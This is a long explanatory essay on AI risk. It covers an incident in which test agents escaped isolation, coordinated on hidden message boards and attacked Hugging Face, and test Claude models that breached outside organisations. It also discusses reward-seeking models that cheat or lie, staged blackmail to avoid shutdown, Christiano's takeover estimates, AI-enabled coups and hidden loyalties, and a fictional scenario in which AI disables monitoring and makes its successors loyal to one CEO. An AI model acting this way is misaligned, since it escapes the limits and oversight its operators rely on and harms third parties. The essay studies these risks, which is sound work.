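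The inquiry had serious limits. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the quality of the company's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Many of the about 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a short word), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their account of the agents' actions is probably more reliable than their account of the agents' goals, although they could support the latter by quoting the agents' reasoning directly.

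### An accident that people could have prevented

The incident was an accident by the usual definition, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company. Willison called it an "accidental attack". But there had been warning signs. Agents had used an earlier message board since May, and late that month an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The managers who handled it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Their staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed.

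Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This is close to what Krueger had in mind. OpenAI had enough information to see the danger, but the people who had it were not the ones who decided to restart the tests. A court may or may not call that negligence, but better communication within OpenAI might well have prevented the attack.

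Tests that went wrong also affected organisations other than Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that two named Claude models and an internal one had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

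TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, also mentions staged experiments in which models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid shutdown. The cases above are better evidence, because a model may behave differently in a story, and Hugging Face was a real company with real data. However, the agents in the July attack were also taking a hacking test, which encouraged them to look for weaknesses.

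### The sceptical reading

Someone who doubts that AI systems will seek power can explain these incidents as ordinary failures of configuration and security. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and very large computing budgets, isolated them badly, and ran them with fewer safeguards than usual. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* asserts that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, companies could prevent a repeat with known methods.

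CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. The weak security would have done no harm in July if the agents had stopped when they found that their tasks were impossible, and good isolation would have contained them however badly they behaved. Since either would have been enough, the incident does not show which one people can rely on later. The claim about guardrails comes only from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine the safeguards.

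The sceptics have a stronger case about motive. The agents acquired passwords and computers to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found no plan to rule anyone. The incident supports Bostrom's claim that access and resources are useful for many goals. It is much weaker evidence that an agent would want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which Thorstad treats as a separate claim. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. TVW quotes him as saying "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

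### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano sees the same incident as an early version of something much worse. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and runs the Alignment Research Center. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, though he speaks for himself. In his Hinton Lectures, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

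In the lectures, as Christiano and Wiblin present them, a takeover means that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. A president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American military. The systems would have a decisive advantage, though many could share it instead of one agent holding it alone. Christiano thinks many people would probably die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

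His explanation is that current training methods produce models that seek high scores, and some of these models cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If a task is hard enough, the best way to get a high score may be to take control of the scoring, and then to keep people from taking it back. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the July agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that they did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

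Those are large omissions, since they separate cheating in a test from a bid for power. But the agents came closer to a bid for power than the attack on Hugging Face alone would suggest. They ended up in control of the OpenAI cluster that ran their evaluation, and people regained control because the agents did not try very hard to keep it. Christiano thinks recovery could be difficult if far more capable models gained the same kind of control.

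Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that many people doubt this step, and lists several ways such an incident might end well. An agent could get its reward and have no further use for the computers it had taken over. It could decide that the risks were too high, or people could notice before the damage became irreversible. An agent whose only goal is to pass one test has little reason to defend its score afterwards. Christiano's fear is more convincing for agents with projects lasting months or years, because they would have something to protect for that long.

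### How likely he thinks a takeover is

Christiano has given several estimates, which differ in the period they cover and in what they assume about developers:

| Date (2026) | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| September | 4% within a year, 15% within three years | None reported |
| 9 November | "Something like a coin flip", with no time limit | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
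| 16 November | Closer to 10% than to 1% within a year | His overall expectation |

The September figures come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which takes them from Gizmodo. They imply that Christiano expected the danger to grow, because a constant 4% a year would give only about 11.5% over three years. His estimate for the next year then more than doubled in about two months. He said he had changed his mind about speed because of how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and because of evidence from METR and Anthropic that AI progress had roughly doubled in pace. Infobae reports that he raised his estimated chance of a sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds, based on data he considers weak.

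In the interview of 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If a takeover required superintelligence, and the even chance of takeover he gives for the fastest path applied once it existed, the risk for the year would be about 17%. That agrees with his remark in the same interview that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. The agreement does not make the figures more reliable, since both inputs are his own guesses. He told his audience in Toronto that no quantitative model exists and that any number is a subjective opinion.

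Infobae also reports Gizmodo's observation that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check someone's evidence, but it doesn't prove the evidence wrong.

Christiano also said that, for most people in the hall, the most likely cause of death was an "AI accident". He has warned about this danger and thinks developers could reduce it by slowing down. So he uses "accident" as Byrnes and Shah do, for harm that nobody wants, even if someone foresees it.

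### What surveys of researchers show

Most AI researchers give lower figures than Christiano's coin flip, though usually for different questions. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher surveyed by the research group AI Impacts saw "something like a 10% chance" that AI would kill everyone if people kept building it. That is a simplification. AI Impacts' largest survey, which Grace and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took place in late 2023 and received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Different groups of respondents answered different versions of the question:

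| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |

The 10% figure comes from the question about losing control. It also covers futures in which humans survive but permanently lose their power, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AI "kills us all". The answers to the two questions are also hard to reconcile. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median is twice as high. Separate groups answered the two questions, but the groups were large, and the most likely explanation is that the wording made people think of a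 danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Expertise in building AI systems also does not make someone good at forecasting their effects. The survey took place more than two years before agents broke into Hugging Face. It is good evidence that concern about extinction or permanent disempowerment extends well beyond a few campaigners, but poor evidence about whether the true risk is 5%, 10% or something else.

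## Misuse: weapons in many hands, power in a few

An AI system that never caused an accident could still help people do terrible things. AI might give many people the means of mass destruction, which so far have belonged almost entirely to states, or it might allow a few people to rule everyone else. The obvious remedies for these two dangers conflict. If developers keep their most capable systems away from the public, catastrophic attacks become less likely, but the few people with access may find it easier to seize power.

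### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for technologies that mainly help people, or grey, for those that also do harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that humanity has avoided black balls more by luck than by care. Only governments have built nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to produce, but nobody chose the physics that makes them so. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have made such a bomb at home, and the very few people who wanted to destroy a city could have done it.

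He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

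Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten million would carry out a devastating attack if able to. If only 10,000 specialists have the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If AI extends the ability to 100 million people, that number rises to 10, although nobody has become more violent. The increase would be much smaller if AI supplied only knowledge, since attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

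Bostrom considers four responses: holding back dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, making policing much more effective and strengthening global governance. To illustrate the policing, he describes a device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear, while AI searches the recordings for signs of an attack. He acknowledges that building such a system would create a risk of totalitarian rule even if its builders did not intend it. A government that adopted the system to prevent catastrophic attacks would already have much of what a dictator needs.

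### How much AI helps an attacker

The best direct evidence on biological weapons comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of reconstructing a virus. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

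That is about four people against five, so the difference means little. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect that could still be dangerous. With so few successes in either group, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The models are also more than a year old. A trained biologist might gain more from AI than a novice, because they can already do the manual work and recognise bad advice.

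In its 2026 assessments, Anthropic identified skilled groups as a concern. Its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. There are far fewer well-resourced groups than novices, so this falls short of Bostrom's scenario in which almost anyone can cause devastation. But such groups have the money and staff to use good advice.

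AI models have crossed more thresholds for computer attacks. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first with "High" cyber capability, though only as a precaution. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities.

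The companies set these thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them. A precautionary decision means only that the company could not rule out the danger. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair software flaws, often within hours. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a similar gain in ability would probably favour attackers more in biology than in computing.

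### Why a catastrophe is not yet extinction

Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion deaths, far more than in any disaster in recorded history, but about seven billion people would survive. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which probably killed at least a third of its population.

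Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive. To kill everyone, attackers would have to reach people on remote islands, at polar research stations and in submarines, many of whom would have time to isolate themselves. But several engineered diseases released together could do more damage than one, and survivors might be too scattered to rebuild. Ord's subjective estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century is about 1 in 30, which includes the chance of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

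The reaction to an attack could also cause an existential catastrophe. After a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions, frightened people might accept total surveillance, and the officials in charge might never give it up. A permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe, so a small group that used AI to rule could destroy humanity's potential without killing many people.

### Why rulers need other people

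Extreme power concentration means that a very small group of people controls the decisions that matter for everyone. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* also requires that most people be severely disempowered and that the new order sustain itself. The world is still far from that. According to *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, over two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than about a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

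Even dictators have always depended on soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and clerks, who can refuse orders, carry them out slowly or warn the victims. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many held back, and legislators got inside and voted to end martial law within hours.

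In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination problems. Officers have reason to join a coup if they expect it to succeed and to stay away if they expect it to fail, so plotters try to make success look inevitable. A commander with enough obedient machines would not have to persuade anyone, because each machine would obey orders regardless of what the others did.

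Dictators also have trouble finding good subordinates. A brilliant general is useful in a war but well placed to start a coup, so dictators often choose loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026), based on an article by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes how AI could help dictators by monitoring subordinates or replacing them. AI could watch for signs of disloyalty, such as a change in an official's spending or meetings, without relying on informants who have interests of their own.

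Gunitsky does not expect this to go smoothly. He retells a Stanisław Lem story in which a paranoid king merges himself with his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, and his own dreams then conspire against him. Human officials may also resist. One of Gunitsky's examples is Zero Trust, a Chinese system for detecting corruption. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the system had caught more than 8,000 officials and that some local governments had stopped using it.

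AI can help a dictator's opponents too. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) says AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and expose corruption. However, exposure and protest work partly because officials can change sides and workers can strike. If AI did most of the work of those officials and workers, even a well-organised opposition would have less to threaten the ruler with.

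### Three ways AI could remove the check

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought identify three developments that would make it easier for a small group to seize power. The group could be a company's leaders, a head of government or a few military officials.

The most visible way AI could concentrate power is through an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A president might insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. But soldiers also have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and engineers could easily leave that duty out of a military AI or write it so vaguely that it never applied. Replacing each human unit with AI would look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency. By the time the leader gave an illegal order, there might be too few people left for their refusal to stop it.

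Someone with access to training could also give an AI model a hidden loyalty to one person while making it behave normally. If the model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Armies that bought AI from several suppliers would still be exposed if those suppliers had all used the same compromised model in their research.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. This is encouraging for inspectors with full access, but the model was not much more capable than its inspectors, and nobody was trying to obstruct them.

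A few people could instead gain exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. If an intelligence explosion gave one company a large lead, its leaders could have millions of expert AI advisers before anyone outside the company knew they existed. OpenAI's restriction on Astra's cyber tools shows how exclusive access could arise for good reasons. It makes attacks by the public less likely but leaves the full tools with OpenAI and the people it selects.

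Identical copies of a model will usually make the same choice, while human conspirators can each change their minds. This helps a plotter who controls the model's loyalties. But if developers successfully trained a model to refuse illegal orders, every copy would refuse, and the plotter could not look for a more compliant one. AI soldiers could then be a stronger check on a coup than human soldiers. The outcome depends heavily on who decides what the models will refuse, and on whether outsiders can verify it.

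### How a chief executive could take over

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) is a fictional account that combines hidden loyalties with exclusive access. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and the story uses the same timetable:

1. In July 2027, the chief executive of OpenBrain, the leading AI company, fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations.
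2. In August, he pretends to be investigating spies and gets extra permissions from a few compliant employees. Copies of his AI then switch off the monitoring and retrain the company's next model to serve him, while it appears to follow the official rules.
3. The government sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access. By then the model is already loyal to him, and it makes its successor loyal too.
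4. In early 2028, the AI and the committee persuade the government to combine all American AI projects under OpenBrain, supposedly to stay ahead of China. Suspicious rivals use their own, weaker AI to inspect the new model and find nothing.
5. Businesses and the armed forces adopt the AI. It hides weaknesses in autonomous weapons and promotes the chief executive on social media. One of his allies wins the presidential election, and he gradually becomes the real ruler.

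Someone could take power without staging an open coup. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours about a similar outcome, in which control over information and people's ideological commitments leaves a handful of people in charge of the political decisions that matter.

The story assumes that OpenBrain has solved alignment, that nobody can confidently check an AI's goals, that the company is well ahead of its rivals, and that its chief executive wants power. AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can check a model's goals, it is hard to see how the company could know that it had solved alignment. The chief executive has the same problem, because he couldn't tell an AI that serves him from one that is using him and will later turn on him. The risk of betrayal might deter a cautious plotter, though perhaps not a reckless one.

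### Force, leaks and rivals

A government has more force than a company because it has an army. AI Futures Project thinks that a suitably concerned government should be able to prevent this kind of takeover, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. But the chief executive in the story waits until the army depends on his AI instead of fighting it, as in the scenario from Cotra described earlier. Superior force would protect the state only if officials inspected the AI properly before they relied on it, or kept enough forces that did not use it.

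Conspiracies also tend to leak. If each person who knows about a plot has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, a plot with 20 members has a 64% chance of exposure, and one with two members has about 10%. The fictional chief executive needs few human helpers because AI does nearly all the work. Such a plot would be difficult in late 2026, when people still direct AI research and many employees could notice an unexplained change to a model's training. It would become easier as the company automated its research and fewer people understood the work.

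Close rivals would make a takeover harder still. In the story, OpenBrain keeps a lead of three to six months over other American companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was three points behind on another index. Outsiders can't compare the companies' unreleased models in the same way, so the true gap could be larger. A government could also end the competition by combining the projects, as it does in the story.

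One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts that manipulating social media and politicians would achieve much. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of a chief executive's takeover by at most ten, and that the odds without hidden loyalties are too low for this to make success likely. The objection depends on the starting figure, because multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 0.1% chance to only about 1% but a 5% chance to about 34%. The guess does not cover hidden weaknesses in weapons.

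### How likely a seizure of power is

In a November 2026 post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus 2026), the pseudonymous author gives a probability for each of the main routes by which a very small group could take control of humanity's future. The AI Futures team had earlier made its own guesses about chief executives:

| Outcome | Condition | Estimate |
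|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future (nonplus) | Superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved | About 23% |
| The same, through routes that involve only a company leader (nonplus) | As above | About 8% |
| A chief executive uses AI to become dictator (AI Futures Project) | Humanity avoids an AI takeover | 2% to 20% |

These figures are largely judgement, since there is no historical record from which to calculate them. To produce them, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. The limit of 25 people is arbitrary, since a permanent regime run by 50 people would hardly be better.

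The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. If someone thinks the first is 70% likely, and the second is then 50% likely, the overall chance of rule by fewer than 25 people is about 8%. If better research raised the chance of solving alignment to 80%, the overall chance would rise to about 13%, unless the research also made power harder to seize. This is not an argument against alignment research, because AI systems may take control themselves if alignment fails.

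Heads of government are involved in most of the risk that nonplus describes. The largest risks are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. A company leader acting alone has to get past the government, whereas a head of government already commands its police and armed forces. An autocrat has often weakened the courts and the legislature too, so the need for human cooperation may be the main remaining check. A democratic leader faces more checks, but has a claim to legitimacy that a chief executive lacks and could get the technology from the company.

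Forethought nevertheless weakly prefers that a government lead the first project to build artificial general intelligence. A private project's AI would by default answer to the chief executive or to the company's governance, which was not designed to control political power. The chief executive could also outwit the board or collude with it. But if nonplus is right, a government project would remove one of the main obstacles to a takeover, because the state would no longer act as a check on a separate company. The preference makes most sense for a government in which courts, legislators and several agencies could each stop the project's leaders from misusing it.

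### Remedies that conflict, and some that do not

Broad access to AI would protect people from a small group with a monopoly, but it would also help terrorists. Not every remedy involves this trade-off:

| Measure | Effect on catastrophic attacks | Effect on seizures of power |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights of the most capable models | More likely | Probably less likely |
| Give only vetted users the most dangerous capabilities | Less likely | More likely if the group is small and answers to one leader |
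| Train all models, including internal ones, to refuse seriously illegal requests | Less likely | Less likely |
| Let independent inspectors examine training and internal use | Little direct effect | Less likely |

Publishing a model's weights would spread power only to a limited extent, because only organisations with large data centres could run millions of copies. It would more reliably help attackers, since anyone with the right skills can stop a published model from refusing harmful requests. For the most dangerous capabilities, it is probably better to give access only to vetted users, provided that they include rival companies, courts, legislators and independent researchers, and that no single leader chooses them all.

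Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI to assist coups, audits for hidden loyalties, strong security around training, and shared access to powerful capabilities. AI Futures Project suggests powerful models should follow their published rules inside the company, so that no chief executive has a private version that never refuses. A company could adopt most of these measures without giving the public access to dangerous capabilities. A head of government who controlled the inspectors could still order exceptions in secret, so some inspectors would have to answer to a court or legislature that the leader could not dismiss.

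## Why few organisations can build the most capable systems

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, so rules on how developers use those systems would bind only those few. In late 2026, building one takes billions of dollars, access to very large data centres and staff who have trained large models before. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so the leaders often have sole control of a new capability for only months before other organisations match it.

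### The first copy is expensive and the rest are cheap

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a model into three parts. Pre-training, which produces a general model, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular use and costs much less. Running the model costs little per request.

High training costs favour companies with many customers. If a model costs $1 billion to train, that comes to $1,000 per customer with a million customers, but only $10 with 100 million. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. It can also sell the same model to programmers, hospitals and travel agents without training a separate one for each.

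The fixed cost has risen fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a frontier training run would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026 and about a trillion dollars in 2031. Growth must eventually slow, since no industry can outgrow the whole economy indefinitely. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

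Developers have to recover these costs from customers or raise the money from investors. In 2024, many observers thought competition had pushed prices almost down to the cost of running the models, leaving little revenue for training the next one. Google and Meta could pay for training out of their advertising businesses. OpenAI needed investors, and raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. A good model attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for a better model, while a developer that falls behind may lose both. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important role in this and two similar deals.

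### Data centres, chips and power

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025 and is projected to reach $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026, according to Motley Fool figures reported by Quartz (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) puts the companies' 2026 plans at about $725 billion. Not all of this spending is for AI, but few other organisations could spend on that scale.

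A single large AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the cost of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, in Texas, at $23.4 billion in late October 2026 and $31.2 billion on completion. The table below combines two Epoch AI lists, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and another that ranks Colossus 2 higher. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

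| Site | Developer | Power for computing now | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 946 or 1,246 MW, depending on the list | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | Not listed |

Microsoft plans a still larger site in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW by 2028. Epoch AI estimates these figures from evidence such as satellite images and permits, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates show that no single company owns most of the largest sites, but they do not fully measure how much computing power each company has. Epoch AI does not track every site, and a data centre can be used for many things besides training.

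Developers also don't always own the computers they use. Amazon owns the New Carlisle data centre and Oracle owns the one in Abilene. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. Renting makes it easier to enter the market, but it gives owners power over the developers that rent from them. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI while developing its own models. The chip market is even more concentrated. One estimate from February 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at 98%. Some companies that don't train frontier models can therefore delay a frontier training run.

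Large data centres take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power for the sites it covers. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a newcomer who took two years to copy today's largest data centre would open it when the largest had about eleven times its computing capacity.

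The United States has a large advantage over China. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A comparison of two sites does not establish the gap between the countries, but American models are also ahead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

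### How much computing power a model needs

Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use for training, so Epoch AI estimates it. The table lists the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train each model and the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using two editions from 2026, one from May and one from later in the year.

| Model | Developer | Release | Operations in training | Score |
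|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 150 |

If the estimates are right, xAI used almost eight times as much computing power for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Computing power is necessary at the frontier but does not guarantee the lead. The two Chinese models, both open-weight, did even better for their size. DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the computing power.

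### Staff, data and AI's help with research

Experienced researchers are scarce because learning to train a frontier model takes years. Korinek and Vipra observe that they usually prefer employers with plenty of computing power and other good researchers, so newcomers have to pay a premium to hire them away. Universities find it hard to compete. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next generation.

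Data could also favour the incumbents. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while many publishers now block AI developers from collecting theirs. One study found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. But developers can generate some training data with existing models, and additional data may be less valuable to a company that already has a lot, which would help companies with less.

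Leading developers also use their own AI for research. Korinek and Vipra think the resulting feedback loop could eventually create a monopoly unless progress becomes difficult too quickly. Staff and data already make the frontier expensive to reach, and this loop could make it impossible for other companies to catch up. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI now speeds up its developer's research, though nobody has shown that it helps one leading company more than the others.

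### What followers can copy

Leading developers pay to find out what works, and others can often use the results. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it. Most leading developers shared their methods fairly freely until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have since become more secretive.

A follower can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. In 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, resembled the OpenAI model on simple instructions, although later research found that such copies often imitate a model's style better than its abilities. Distillation works best for a follower that already has a strong model. Because it also requires a better model to learn from, it helps followers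 catch up more than it helps them take the lead.

Better methods and cheaper chips make it less expensive for every developer to reach a given level of performance. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3, but to do this they only had to match what OpenAI had done four years earlier rather than its work at the time.

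### A formula for catching up

Suppose today's frontier training run costs C, and the cost of reaching the same capability falls k-fold every year. After t years it costs C/k^t. A follower with a budget of b can afford it once that amount has fallen to b, which takes

t = ln(C/b) / ln(k) years.

If a training run costs $1 billion, a developer with $10 million has to wait for the price to fall a hundredfold before repeating it. That takes 4.2 years if the price falls by a factor of 3 each year, and 2.6 years if it falls by a factor of 6.

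| Follower's budget | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |

The value of k is uncertain. The fall in the price of GPT-3's performance gives about 3.2. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and the growth rates that Korinek and Vipra cite for computing power and spending imply that a dollar also buys about a third more computing each year. Together, these make k about 4. Comparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5 implies that the computing power needed falls much faster, by about fifteenfold a year. But if OpenAI used only half as much computing power for GPT-5 as Epoch AI guesses, that figure drops below six. DeepSeek may also have learned from stronger models, in which case the developers of those models paid for part of its progress.

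The formula gives the time needed to reach today's frontier, but the frontier will have advanced by then. Suppose the leader triples its spending every year and k is 3. What the leader can buy then grows ninefold each year, so a follower with 1% of the leader's budget is about 2.1 years behind. If the follower also triples its spending every year, it stays 2.1 years behind. If its budget stays at $10 million, it takes 4.2 years to match today's frontier, and by then it is 4.2 years behind the new one. Cheaper training eventually lets a small organisation reach any fixed capability, but won't bring it to the frontier.

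### How far open-weight models lag

A user who wants an older capability may not need to train a model, because a published one may already have it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025.

That figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled the test results many times to allow for uncertainty, and counted an open model as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The gap in scores also suggests a lag of about six months, since open models were 8 points behind on average and the best score rose about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

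Other measures give a similar range:

- yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June, matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026.
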